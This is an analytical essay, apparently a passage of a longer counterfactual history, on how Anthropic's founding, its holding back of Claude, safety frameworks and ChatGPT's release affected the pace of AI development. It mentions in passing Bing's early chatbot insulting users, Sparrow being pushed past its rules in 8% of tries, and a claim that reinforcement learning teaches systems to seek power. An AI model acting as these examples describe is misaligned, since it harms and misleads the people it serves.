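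Secrecy might have had more effect on who led the field. Google would have had the best design but little interest in building an enormous general-purpose model, and OpenAI, which wanted to build one, would have lacked the design. Google might then have kept its lead in language AI for several more years. But this scenario is far from what happened, because in 2017 Google published most of its AI research and relied on that openness to recruit scientists. It would have had to change policy across its laboratories to protect a translation program whose importance nobody could yet have measured.

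Such a secret would also have been hard to keep. One of the eight authors, Aidan Gomez, was an intern from the University of Toronto, and all eight eventually left Google. Another, Łukasz Kaiser, went to OpenAI. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI did not disclose the model's size or the compute used to train it.

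## The founding of Anthropic in 2021

In December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper came out, OpenAI announced that Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, was leaving. Several colleagues left with him, including his sister Daniela, who had run safety and policy, Jack Clark, the policy director, and Chris Olah, who studies what happens inside neural networks. Tom Brown and Benjamin Mann, who were listed first and second on the GPT-3 paper, also left, as did Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who were listed first and second on the paper on scaling laws. OpenAI said the group's new project would probably involve less product development and more research. They founded Anthropic in 2021.

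Amodei has denied that his group left OpenAI because of Microsoft's investment or because they objected to selling AI. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that he had helped commercialize GPT-3. He said that arguing with someone else's vision is unproductive and that it is better to leave with people you trust and carry out your own. His group believed that models would keep improving with scale, and that scale alone would not make them safe.

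The journalist Karen Hao gives a more complicated account in *Empire of AI* (2025). She reports that several of the group, including Amodei, complained to individual board members about Altman. They thought he had already settled the Microsoft deal and the release of GPT-3 while letting them believe they had a say. The Amodeis described his behaviour to people around them as "gaslighting" and "psychological abuse". Hao concludes that the quarrel was about both safety and power, since Amodei wanted to develop AI according to his own values. One person who left told her they were "on a clock", because the scaling laws implied that the cost of competing would keep rising. An Anthropic employee who joined in 2021 considers Hao unreliable on the company. On either account, the founders meant to build large models themselves.

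### What else they could have done

The simplest counterfactual is that the group that founded Anthropic stayed at OpenAI. The company would then have kept some of its best scaling researchers, along with people likely to object to a hasty release.

They could also have left to do research that doesn't need the largest models, as Paul Christiano did. He had led OpenAI's work on training models from human preferences before leaving in early 2021 to start the Alignment Research Center, a small nonprofit. But most of Amodei's group thought safety research required frontier models, so it is hard to imagine all of them following Christiano.

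Joining Google was more realistic. Amodei had worked at Google Brain before OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving had moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in 2019. According to Hao, Irving brought a memo arguing for larger language models and circulated it at DeepMind. A group of eight or more researchers making the same case might have ended Google's hesitation about scale well before ChatGPT.

A new rival to OpenAI would probably have appeared without any of Anthropic's founders. Aidan Gomez, who co-wrote the transformer paper, had co-founded Cohere in 2019, and Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind co-founded Inflection in early 2022. In an online argument about Anthropic, one participant claimed that Inflection and Elon Musk's xAI started only because Anthropic had intensified the race. Another replied that ChatGPT would have prompted them anyway, which is plausible for xAI but impossible for Inflection, which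 was founded before ChatGPT was released. Anthropic's founders were therefore fairly replaceable as competitors, but it would have been much harder to find other competitors who thought their own product might kill everyone.

### Lost staff and new money

OpenAI announced GPT-3 fifteen months after GPT-2, and then took another twenty-seven months to finish training GPT-4, in August 2022. The departures to Anthropic may be part of the reason GPT-4 took longer. But GPT-4 also cost much more, and OpenAI and Microsoft had to build a new supercomputer for it, so the dates alone don't show how much the departures mattered. The technology writer Molly White, in *Activity tagged "Anthropic"*, quotes a commentator who thinks OpenAI later lost its lead partly because so many of its people left for Anthropic.

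The people who left OpenAI kept working on AI, so the field lost less than OpenAI did. But they had to write new training software, hire engineers and buy computing time before they could train a model comparable to OpenAI's, and the two teams then worked separately on many of the same problems. In 2021 the split probably delayed improvements to the best available model slightly.

Anthropic gave investors another place to put money. Jaan Tallinn, the Skype programmer who had invested in DeepMind, led its first funding round, which raised $124m in 2021. The cryptocurrency trader Sam Bankman-Fried bought $500m of non-voting shares the next year. In early 2023 WRAL TechWire reported that Google had invested almost $400m. Amazon later invested $8bn.

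How much this money sped up AI depends on where it would have gone otherwise. Google would presumably have spent its share on AI anyway, and Amazon, which had no leading model of its own, would have looked for another partner. Tallinn and Bankman-Fried, however, feared AI and would have been very unlikely to give their money to Google instead.

Tallinn has answered the charge that he helped speed up what he fears. He says the founders could have raised as much from ordinary venture capitalists, perhaps at a better price, but preferred investors who cared less about profit. He accepts his name may have helped with recruiting. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who worries about the same risks, had the chance to invest and declined, partly to avoid signalling approval of the company's plans. Tallinn's claim about venture capital is probably right for the years after ChatGPT, when investors gave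 former OpenAI staff enormous sums, but it is less convincing for 2021. Cohere, which had a famous founder and ordinary investors, raised $40m that September, about a third of Anthropic's first round.

### The chatbot that Anthropic held back

Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022. In a March 2023 statement on safety, the company wrote that it had decided to use Claude for safety research rather than release it. It said it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities and wanted to be careful about demonstrating them. It added that it had begun offering Claude to customers once the gap between Claude and publicly available systems had narrowed.

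By then OpenAI had released ChatGPT, on 30 November 2022. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs OpenAI long running feud shaping the future of AI* (2026) reports that in the weeks before the release, some OpenAI employees were working on a "super-assistant" while the co-founder John Schulman was separately building a chat interface. Four people familiar with the matter said managers had considered launching an assistant in March 2023, together with GPT-4. In mid-November, Altman heard rumours of Anthropic's project and told staff to get a chatbot ready as fast as possible. One of the four recalled suddenly having to "ship this in two weeks".

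Earlier reporting mostly agrees. Khaleej Times' *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*, a reprint of a New York Times story from February 2023, reports that some OpenAI executives feared rivals would upstage them by releasing chatbots before GPT-4. They also thought that releasing a chatbot built on an older model could bring in useful feedback for GPT-4. They decided to release one, and ChatGPT was ready thirteen days later. In November 2023 Hao and Charlie Warzel wrote in *The Atlantic* that the rumours of a rival chatbot concerned Anthropic, citing three people who had been at OpenAI.

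These reporters all relied on anonymous sources from one company, and some may have spoken to the same people. But their accounts, published over three years, agree on the timing, and OpenAI's staff had little reason to keep giving a competitor credit. It is reasonably well established that fear of being beaten hastened the release, and Anthropic was probably the main rival OpenAI had in mind. OpenAI could also have been thinking of Google and Meta, which had both let members of the public try chatbots in August 2022, or of Character.AI, another start-up, which had opened its own in September.

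In a 2023 paper, Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, praised Anthropic's restraint as a costly signal that it would not cut corners. A participant in an online discussion among people who worry about AI was more skeptical. He had the impression that OpenAI's staff had learned what Claude could do, and he gave a 30% chance that someone there had seen or heard about a demonstration and was impressed enough to help bring ChatGPT about. Another participant replied by ranking what a lab can do by how much it speeds up the field, from least to most: building nothing, building in complete secrecy, building something that competitors hear about, showing it off, and releasing it. Anthropic's actions fall in the middle of that ranking, below OpenAI's release of ChatGPT, which set off the boom.

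The leak mattered even if it contained no technical secrets. OpenAI already had a suitable model and a half-built interface, so news that a competitor might launch was enough to prompt OpenAI to launch its own product.

Whether Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back looks good or bad therefore depends on the baseline. Compared with a release in the summer of 2022, it may have delayed the chatbot boom by several months. But if Anthropic had never existed, OpenAI might have waited until March 2023 to release its chatbot. Holding Claude back also let OpenAI go first, which helped decide which company's chatbot became famous.

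### An estimate of three to five months

The best-known attempt to quantify Anthropic's effect comes from a comment thread. Karnofsky (2023), in *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, argued that a "successful, careful AI lab" could reduce the danger from AI. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, the foundation that had given OpenAI $30 million. He disclosed in the post that his wife, Daniela Amodei, was president of Anthropic and owned a lot of its shares.

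A commenter who wanted AI to slow down replied that such a lab would instead make the leader run faster. He guessed that over the previous nine months Anthropic had brought advanced AI forward by three to five months and caused two significant new features that would not otherwise have appeared. His reasoning had three steps:

1. OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier than it would have done without Anthropic.
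2. Google had not been a serious competitor for months, so without Anthropic, OpenAI could have rested on each product instead of adding features such as plug-ins.
3. Earlier products attract money, chips and talent earlier, so they bring later systems forward by at least as much.

The evidence for the first step is good for ChatGPT and poor for GPT-4. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, so if ChatGPT would otherwise have come out at the same time, it was 104 days early. That is close to the most it could have been early, unless GPT-4 would also have come out later. But OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 three months before the rumours, and the New York Times reported that the company had always planned to release it in early 2023, as it did. Anthropic's founders had also taken their experience of scaling with them, which if anything would have delayed GPT-4.

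The dates don't fit the second step well. OpenAI announced plug-ins nine days after Anthropic first sold Claude, and can hardly have designed them in response. Context length, the amount of text a model can take in at once, is a better example. Anthropic raised Claude's to 100,000 tokens in May 2023, when the largest version of GPT-4 took about 33,000, and OpenAI offered 128,000 six months later. Competition may well have hurried that change. The longer context made the product more convenient for customers but didn't make the underlying model much more capable.

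Karnofsky mostly disputed the third step. He called it a big leap to infer that releasing a product some months early would bring transformative AI forward by the same amount. He argued that OpenAI and its rivals already had plenty of money and would have worked at close to full speed between November and March even without a public chatbot. GPT-4 would have impressed investors just as much when it was released. If the hype after ChatGPT was so great that only time limited how fast money could arrive, releasing it three months earlier would bring all later investment forward by three months. If investors instead respond to the best system they can see, the early release would change little, because GPT-4 overtook ChatGPT. He guessed that the truth lay between these two cases. He also pointed out that without ChatGPT, politicians would have started paying attention later, which matters to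 anyone hoping that regulation will slow AI.

The commenter thought three to five months was a lower bound, because AI helps to build better AI. But if every later event happens three months sooner, the total gain is still three months, however steep the growth in between. The gain exceeds three months only if the race also raises the rate of growth. It may have done so by convincing more companies that they could compete, though he offered no way to measure this.

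Both men had reasons to reach their conclusions, and neither made a calculation. The dates suggest that Anthropic brought the release of ChatGPT forward by up to three and a half months, and that of more capable models by less, at least until mid-2023. Karnofsky conceded that in mid-2022 he had been much more worried that a careful lab would accelerate the field, and that he became less worried mainly because ChatGPT had already come out and done most of the damage.

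### Whether a careful lab pulls its rivals upward

Amodei says Anthropic can start a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its safety practices to avoid looking worse. In Karnofsky's account of how this might work, someone writes an imperfect voluntary standard under which a developer may not deploy or enlarge a model with certain dangerous abilities until it has strong protections. Several top labs sign up, after which a lab that hasn't signed looks odd and has more trouble attracting staff and customers. Governments then copy the standard, because they prefer rules that are already working. Karnofsky based this on the way food companies had adopted farm animal welfare pledges one after another. He thought a competitive lab could help, since companies copy an existing practice much more readily than they invent one.

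Three months later, Anthropic published such a standard, its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels by how dangerous they were, and set out the security and testing each level required. Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if a model reached a level before the protections for that level were ready. Similar frameworks soon followed.

| Company | Framework | Published | Nearest government summit |
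|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 19 September 2023 | Six weeks before Bletchley Park |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 18 December 2023 | Seven weeks after Bletchley Park |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 17 May 2024 | Four days before Seoul |

The order fits Amodei's theory, but governments were also pressing companies to act. Before the Bletchley Park summit, the British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies, including one on "responsible capability scaling". In Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks of this kind. Google DeepMind would have needed something to present there regardless of what Anthropic did. However, Anthropic's staff had been promoting their policy to British and American officials, so some of the government pressure may have come indirectly from Anthropic.

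The labs also shared ideas and people. In May 2023 Toby Shevlane and co-authors from DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Christiano's centre had proposed testing models for dangerous abilities and using the results to decide on training and release. Christiano's centre had already tested GPT-4 before its launch, and it advised Anthropic on the new policy. This looks like another case of multiple discovery. Without Anthropic, the other two companies would probably still have published frameworks by mid-2024, though perhaps vaguer ones. Anthropic's most likely contribution was a worked example with an explicit promise to stop.

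California's SB 53, passed in September 2025 with Anthropic's endorsement, also resembles Karnofsky's forecast. It requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them.

Companies can copy a published safety framework more easily than behaviour that requires sacrifice. Anthropic had promised to define its fourth safety level before it reached the third. It revised the policy in 2024, and in May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under the third level's protections with the fourth still undefined. Competitors can evidently lower each other's standards as well as raise them. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its own requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without similar safeguards. In 2026 Anthropic weakened its promise to pause, for a related reason.

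Any improvement in standards due to Anthropic has to be weighed against the split's effect on OpenAI. The founders included people who had argued there for more caution, and they had all left by the time Altman gave his staff two weeks to produce a chatbot. If they had stayed, they might have lost that argument too, as they believed they had lost earlier ones. But Anthropic brought cautious people together partly by taking them from OpenAI, and the loss to OpenAI is harder for outsiders to see than the gain to Anthropic.

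Some have suggested that it matters which company wins because the companies build different kinds of AI. In the 2023 thread, one participant considered OpenAI and Anthropic much safer than DeepMind because DeepMind relied on reinforcement learning. He thought this method teaches a system to seek power as a means to its goals. Another replied that the technology mattered rather than the company, and that DeepMind built language models too. The second view has held up better, since all three companies now use a lot of reinforcement learning to train language models.

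### The charge of "moderate accelerationism"

In 2025 a critic who had spent years in the AI safety community published a long essay criticizing Anthropic's founders. He called them "moderate accelerationists", meaning people who sped up AI while offering flawed arguments that this made it safer. He described the essay as a one-sided countercase.

Much of the criticism concerns what Anthropic's founders did before starting the company. According to Hao, some OpenAI researchers wanted to scale up gradually after GPT-2, but Amodei insisted on using all 10,000 chips of Microsoft's new supercomputer at once. He argued that OpenAI should build the largest model as fast as possible and delay releasing it, which would give OpenAI time to work on safety. Altman then sold access to GPT-3. Amodei's group had already published the scaling laws that explained why such models were worth building. The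 critic guesses that OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. He cites Hao's conclusion that neither Google nor Chinese companies fully committed to scale until ChatGPT had shown that it would pay.

That evidence concerns when companies spent without limit, but they could build large models before then. DeepMind had finished Gopher by the end of 2020, and in April 2022 Google described PaLM, which had three times as many parameters as GPT-3. A few years is therefore too long an estimate for the underlying model, though it is more plausible for a popular product. This part of the case also counts against the founders' work at OpenAI more than against their decision to leave.

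Christiano has defended the early scaling on other grounds. He argues that if AI had advanced more slowly, cheap hardware would have accumulated, and somebody could later have used it to make a sudden, disruptive jump. He guesses that avoiding this did more good than all the extra safety research that a slower pace would have allowed. The critic answers that buying chips leads manufacturers to build more of them, so early spending increases the supply of hardware. Nvidia's expansion since 2022 suggests the critic is at least partly right.

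His case against Anthropic itself is stronger. Many supporters understood that the company would not push the frontier. Dustin Moskovitz, one of its first investors, reportedly believed this was an explicit policy, but some employees later said it was a priority in the early years and had never been promised. In April 2023 *TechCrunch* obtained a presentation in which Anthropic told investors that it planned to spend about a billion dollars over eighteen months on a model ten times more capable than the best then available. It also predicted that the companies that trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. In October 2024 Anthropic became the first leading lab to release a model that could operate a computer by viewing the screen and controlling the mouse.

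The critic adds that Anthropic worked with the American military and opposed parts of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have let the state sue developers before any catastrophe occurred. After the bill was amended, Anthropic said that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, but the governor vetoed it. Anthropic's objections show that it wanted lighter rules than many safety advocates did. It was still less hostile to the bill than OpenAI, Google and Meta, which opposed it. Musk, who owned xAI, publicly backed it.

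The employee who distrusts Hao replied that many of the factual claims were wrong. Before joining, he had written down conditions under which he would resign, and he said none had been met. His statement is some evidence, since he could see inside the company, but readers can't check the private information behind it. He and the critic also disagree about whether commercial success can be part of a plan for safety.

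Another defender argued more generally that if everyone who fears AI refuses to work at the frontier, the main effect is that the people who do work there care less about the danger, and any delay is small by comparison. Karnofsky makes a related point about the excuse that someone else would do the same work. He accepts that it would be better if few people built advanced AI, but argues that most AI researchers are not worried about extinction, so they wouldn't stop because the worried ones did. He joined Anthropic in 2025 and told Robert Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that some ways of reducing the risk are open only to "a competitive frontier AI company".

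Whether this works depends on how much the extra competitor speeds up the others, and Anthropic's position among them has changed. In 2023 Karnofsky thought a careful lab could keep its effect on the pace of AI small by never releasing anything more advanced than its rivals had. By September 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was at the top of the Intelligence Index published by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models (*Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*). Other companies try to beat the leading model, so Anthropic's small effect in 2022 and early 2023 is a poor guide to how much it speeds up the field today.

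## The release of ChatGPT in November 2022

On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free website where anyone with an account could ask questions and follow-ups and get answers in ordinary prose, without programming. Its model came from the GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training early that year, and programmers had been paying to use similar models for months. OpenAI had added a chat window and some extra training for conversation.

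OpenAI (2022) described this training in its launch post. People hired as trainers first wrote conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate these conversations. Trainers then ranked several replies to the same message. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which replies people would prefer. Finally, a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the chatbot so that its replies scored higher with the reward model. The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and OpenAI had already used it for InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. ChatGPT still made things up, and OpenAI warned that this was hard to fix, partly because the training had no source of truth to check answers against.

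A million people signed up for ChatGPT within five days of its release. The bank UBS estimated that 100 million people used it in January 2023, which would have made it the fastest-growing consumer application in history.

### Why OpenAI released it when it did

OpenAI had finished training a much better model, GPT-4, in August, but it was probably not ready for the public in November. In February 2023 Microsoft put an early version of GPT-4 into its search engine, Bing, and the resulting chatbot insulted some users and told a reporter that it loved him.

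That left OpenAI's managers with at least three choices. They could wait a few months and launch a chatbot with GPT-4, give up on a general chatbot and build tools for particular fields, or release something weaker straight away. They seem to have nearly chosen the second. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes a Forbes report from February 2023 that OpenAI nearly didn't release ChatGPT. Greg Brockman told Forbes that "none of us were that enamored by it". Forbes reported that the company had shelved the chatbot in the autumn to work on specialized versions, then changed its mind in November when those failed to catch on with its own staff. Rumours of Anthropic's unreleased chatbot also hurried the decision. Khaleej Times reports that an executive announced the product to employees as "Chat with GPT-3.5".

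Hardly anyone at OpenAI expected ChatGPT to be a big success. Willison (2023) quotes an account in which many employees, including some who worked on safety, didn't notice the launch. Others bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. So although OpenAI decided when to release ChatGPT, the boom that followed wasn't its decision.

OpenAI thought much harder about the effects of releasing GPT-4. The *GPT-4 System Card* defines "acceleration risk" as the danger that a release would set off a race, lower safety standards and bring advanced AI sooner. OpenAI recruited forecasters with good records to predict how different launch plans would change that risk. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce it, and so would a quieter announcement. OpenAI added that it had learned from recent launches that a quiet announcement may not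 help much when people can easily try the new abilities. ChatGPT, which it had announced as a modest research preview, fits that description.

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, about seven months after training it. It attributed six of those months to safety work and cited concern about accelerating AI development as one reason for the wait. A further six-month delay would have moved the launch to September. But the forecasts concerned GPT-4, and the race they were meant to help avoid had already started by then. OpenAI had released ChatGPT on two weeks' notice, and there is no sign that it asked forecasters about that release first.

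### The chatbots that rivals already had

OpenAI's competitors had been building chatbots for years, and Anthropic was not the only one keeping a good one to itself.

| System | Developer | Description | Who could use it on 30 November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | Google | Conversation model with 137 billion parameters, announced in May 2021 | Small groups of volunteers, in restricted demonstrations |
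| Sparrow | DeepMind | Chinchilla with RLHF, 23 rules of conduct and web search | Researchers and paid testers |
| BlenderBot 3 | Meta | Chatbot with 175 billion parameters and web search | Anyone in the United States |
| Galactica | Meta | Model for scientific writing | Nobody, since Meta had closed the demonstration on 17 November |
| Character.AI | Character.AI | Chatbot that plays fictional and famous characters | Anyone |

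Two of these were already free and open to the public, so a free chat window alone can't explain ChatGPT's success. BlenderBot 3 was as large as GPT-3, but it got attention mostly for offensive or silly remarks. Meta took Galactica down after three days because scientists complained about its invented references and confident nonsense. ChatGPT launched less than two weeks later with a similar weakness, and the public mostly forgave it. This may be because OpenAI promised less, or because people could use ChatGPT for so many things that its errors mattered less to them.

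Sparrow was the closest to ChatGPT in method. DeepMind described it in September 2022, ten weeks before ChatGPT's release. Testers judged its answers to factual questions plausible and supported by evidence 78% of the time, and people who tried to make it break its rules succeeded 8% of the time. In January 2023, DeepMind was considering a private trial of Sparrow later that year. If Sparrow had come first, a few thousand invited people might have used it that spring, with much less publicity than ChatGPT received.

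Character.AI shows how hard it is for a company to hold a technology back. Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, and Daniel De Freitas built the chatbots Meena and LaMDA at Google and wanted the company to release them. Google refused, so they left in 2021 and founded Character.AI, which released its own chatbot. This supports the structural view that somebody will launch a product if there is demand for it. But Character.AI's chatbot was meant for entertainment, and it didn't lead Google to change its plans.

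### Google's "few months"

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said at a conference in San Francisco in October 2025 that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line", according to NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too*. He said the chatbot still had a lot of problems and people would not have been comfortable with Google releasing it in that state. He didn't name it, but he described it as the one an engineer had believed to be sentient, which was LaMDA.

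Pichai's claim is about pace. He had a reason to make the delay sound short, because a long one would mean that Google invented the transformer, built a chatbot with it and then failed to act on either. He was also speaking on stage three years later, and he qualified the claim with "probably" and "maybe".

Google's response to ChatGPT gives some idea of how fast it could release a chatbot. In December 2022 the New York Times reported that managers had declared a "code red" and that Pichai had moved several teams onto AI products. City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round* reports that he has since confirmed the pressure inside the company and said Google had been cautious because it had more reputation to lose than OpenAI. Even with the emergency effort, Google did not open its chatbot, Bard, to the public until 21 March 2023, 111 days after ChatGPT's release. If Google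 would have launched a few months after November 2022 anyway, the emergency saved it almost no time.

Without ChatGPT, Google would probably have waited longer to release a chatbot. It had already had LaMDA for a year and a half, and the problems that had kept it from releasing a chatbot remained when it released Bard. Bard gave a wrong answer about a space telescope in an advertisement, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Google accepted that kind of risk because ChatGPT had made waiting look worse.

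But the competitor could have been another chatbot. OpenAI had shown GPT-4 to Microsoft in the summer of 2022 and planned to release it in early 2023. Microsoft had started building its Bing chatbot before ChatGPT existed, and announced it on 7 February 2023, ten weeks after ChatGPT's release. These projects are much better evidence than Pichai's recollection, because they were under way before anyone could react to ChatGPT. They suggest that without ChatGPT, the public would still have had a capable chatbot by about March 2023, and that Google would have been alarmed then. Microsoft might have been slower or more cautious without knowing how many people wanted a chatbot, so perhaps the delay would have been somewhat longer than 15 weeks. A delay of a year or more would have required Microsoft and OpenAI to abandon plans they had already made.

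### Hassabis's slower path

Demis Hassabis also considers how AI might have developed differently, but he is mostly concerned with its direction. His remark about keeping AI in the laboratory for longer comes from an August 2025 Guardian interview, where he added that more work like AlphaFold might have cured cancer. Briefly's *Demis Hassabis on our AI future*, a digest of that interview, describes him as both a booster and an apologist for AI.

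The video journalist Cleo Abram, in *The Hardest Problem AI Ever Solved, with Google DeepMind CEO*, read the remark back to Hassabis in April 2026 and asked what the change had gained and lost. He said he would have liked the world's best scientists to build AGI together, as physicists do at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and to understand each step before taking the next. He thought this might have taken "a decade, even a two decades longer", but that specialized systems like AlphaFold would have produced medicines, materials and sources of energy in the meantime. He also said that the actual course has made progress faster, given the public systems only three to six months behind the ones in the laboratories, let society get used to AI in small steps, and allowed millions of users to find faults that no internal test would.

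He is describing the history he would have preferred, and cancelling one product launch would not have produced it. Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and the Chinese companies would all have had to stop competing and join a shared project. Under the minimal-rewrite rule, that history is a very distant alternative. The nearest alternative without ChatGPT is a similar race that starts a few months later.

Hassabis has an interest too, because he ran research at the company that came second, and his account presents a commercial defeat as a matter of principle. He did hold the view early, though. In Time's *DeepMind’s CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He’s Urging Caution*, published six weeks after ChatGPT's release, he was already arguing against "moving fast and breaking things". But he also told Abram that DeepMind had "fairly equivalent systems" when ChatGPT came out, and that the people building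 them were too aware of the flaws to see that the public would find them useful anyway. ChannelNews' *Google Admits Being Blitzed By OpenAi In The Gen Ai Race* reports a similar admission at a conference in Barcelona, where he said Google hadn't expected OpenAI to launch before fixing the defects. By his own account, then, Google held back partly out of caution and partly because it misjudged the market, and a company that holds a product back for the second reason will release it as soon as it notices the mistake.

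The commentator Philipp Dubach argues in *Do Not Disturb My Circles* that the chatbot race did great harm to science. He estimates that the final training of AlphaFold 2 cost less than $1 million, using 128 of Google's AI chips for about 11 days. Google could always have afforded more projects like that, he argues, so the race took attention from DeepMind rather than money. He compares DeepMind to Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly AT&T. Bell Labs produced the transistor and the laser while the monopoly funded it, and shrank after the government broke up AT&T in 1984. Google's search profits had protected DeepMind in the same way until ChatGPT was released.

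Dubach rejects the reply that chatbots pay for data centres and attract talent that science can use later. He argues that most of the new data centres exist to answer chatbot users' questions and that most of the new engineers know nothing about chemistry.

He is probably right that attention moved. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain under Hassabis and assigned the new division to build Gemini. Google also began holding back research papers that might help competitors. But several of the achievements he credits to undisturbed scientists came after ChatGPT. DeepMind published its 2.2 million predicted crystal structures in November 2023, and AlphaGenome, which predicts the effects of genetic mutations, in 2025. AlphaEvolve, which searches for better algorithms, runs on Gemini. His figure for AlphaFold also leaves out salaries and failed experiments, and DeepMind was losing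 hundreds of millions of pounds a year at the time. The release of ChatGPT did change the direction of Google's research, but nobody has shown that Google does less science than it otherwise would have.

### An argument about $10 billion

The most detailed attempt to quantify ChatGPT's effect comes from an online argument in January 2023 between Paul Christiano and a critic of his work on RLHF. Christiano had done that work at OpenAI as a step towards safer AI. The critic thought that RLHF had made ChatGPT possible and that ChatGPT alone had sped up AI as much as an extra $10 billion of investment would have.

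They disagreed first about whether RLHF had mattered much. Christiano thought that training on good examples of dialogue would have worked nearly as well, and that ChatGPT took off because it was easy to use and people hadn't realized how good language models had become. The critic replied that RLHF gave developers much finer control, for instance over offensive answers, which had ruined earlier chatbots. In his view, OpenAI's offshoot Anthropic was the only other lab working on capabilities that had built the machinery for it.

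The critic overlooked Sparrow, which DeepMind had trained with RLHF months before. Sparrow doesn't settle the matter, however, because the critic had asked for a team with no connection to Christiano, and Geoffrey Irving, one of Sparrow's senior authors, had worked on RLHF with him at OpenAI. The evidence from OpenAI's models is also ambiguous. OpenAI had released one version of GPT-3.5 tuned on good examples and, days before ChatGPT, another tuned with RLHF. Christiano called the difference between them real but modest, and others pointed out that OpenAI might have changed more than the tuning.

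The critic guessed that the world would invest $200–500 billion in AI in 2023. He thought this could easily have been 50% higher or lower, and that products accounted for about half of that variation, or $50–125 billion. He arrived at his $10 billion by assigning 8–20% of that half to the most successful AI product ever.

Christiano had objected that if people credited such large effects to every event, from the transformer to Microsoft's investment, the effects would add up to many times the variation to be explained. He later withdrew part of this objection. The squares of independent effects add up, so if investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent events could each move it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100². Many of the decisions in this history could therefore have made a noticeable difference without any one of them determining the result.

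Once Christiano saw how broadly the critic was defining investment, he accepted the $10 billion figure. It was 2–5% of the total, and he guessed that a lasting increase of that size would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks. Including the release's other effects, he guessed one to four weeks. The critic answered that the money ChatGPT attracted would go much more directly towards AGI than the average AI investment, so each dollar should count three to five times as much. He also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had transformed the race, and estimated 8–16 weeks in all.

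Neither man showed how he converted dollars into weeks, but a simple model roughly reproduces Christiano's answer. Suppose that training compute grows fourfold a year and that extra money buys proportionally more compute. If investment is permanently higher by a fraction *s*, developers reach any given amount of compute ln(1 + *s*) / ln 4 years sooner.

| Assumption about the $10 billion | Effective share of investment | Acceleration |
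|---|---|---|
| It counts like any other AI money | 2–5% | 0.7–1.8 weeks |
| Each dollar counts three to five times | 6–25% | 2–8 weeks |
| It counts like any other, but the total is only $50 billion | 20% | 7 weeks |

The last row comes from another participant, who thought the critic's total was far too high. If a single technology company invested $50 billion in a year, spending $300,000 on each employee and twice that on equipment for each, it would need about 55,000 people working on AI. He thought $50 billion was closer to the total for all the major companies. His row shouldn't be combined with the critic's multiplier, because both adjust for the large amount of "AI investment" that does little to advance the most capable models.

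On the critic's assumptions, the money accounts for two to eight of his estimated 8–16 weeks, and the rest comes from the chance that the race was transformed. He raised his figure for ChatGPT's impact by half after UBS published its estimate of 100 million users. Using $15 billion raises the upper end of the calculation to about 12 weeks.

All of this assumes that the extra investment would never have come otherwise. Christiano thought it would have come a little later, because the gap between what language models could do and what people thought they could do was bound to close, probably when GPT-4 came out. He suggested asking how much investment the release had brought forward, and by how long. GPT-4 came out 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If GPT-4 would have set off the same boom on its own, ChatGPT can have brought anything forward by at most 15 weeks, and the top of the critic's range is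 slightly too high. The figure would be lower still if some of the progress since then did not depend on the boom.

### What the large companies went on to spend

Both men made their guesses about 2023 early that year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have since published their capital spending, which covers data centres and chips but also warehouses and offices.

| Year | Combined capital spending |
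|---|---|
| 2022 | About $150 billion |
| 2023 | About $150 billion |
| 2024 | About $230 billion |
| 2025 | About $410 billion |
| 2026 (planned) | About $725 billion |

The first three figures come from the companies' accounts. The last two come from *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Dubach gives a lower range of $610–665 billion for 2026.

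The total did not rise in the year after ChatGPT's release. Microsoft spent about $10 billion more than in 2022, but Amazon cut its spending on warehouses by about as much. However, the money bought different things in 2023. Nvidia's sales of chips and equipment for data centres rose from $15 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2023 to $47.5 billion in the next. The critic's $10 billion estimate of what followed ChatGPT now looks low, since it would be a bit less than a third of that increase.

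It is much weaker evidence of what ChatGPT caused. GPT-4 came out early in Nvidia's record year, and many buyers were reacting to that release. The most famous investment of the period was the $10 billion that Microsoft reportedly agreed to put into OpenAI in January 2023, but the Wall Street Journal had reported in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, that the two companies were in advanced talks about new funding. Microsoft had already decided to invest more by then, or was close to deciding, though ChatGPT may have raised the price or the amount.

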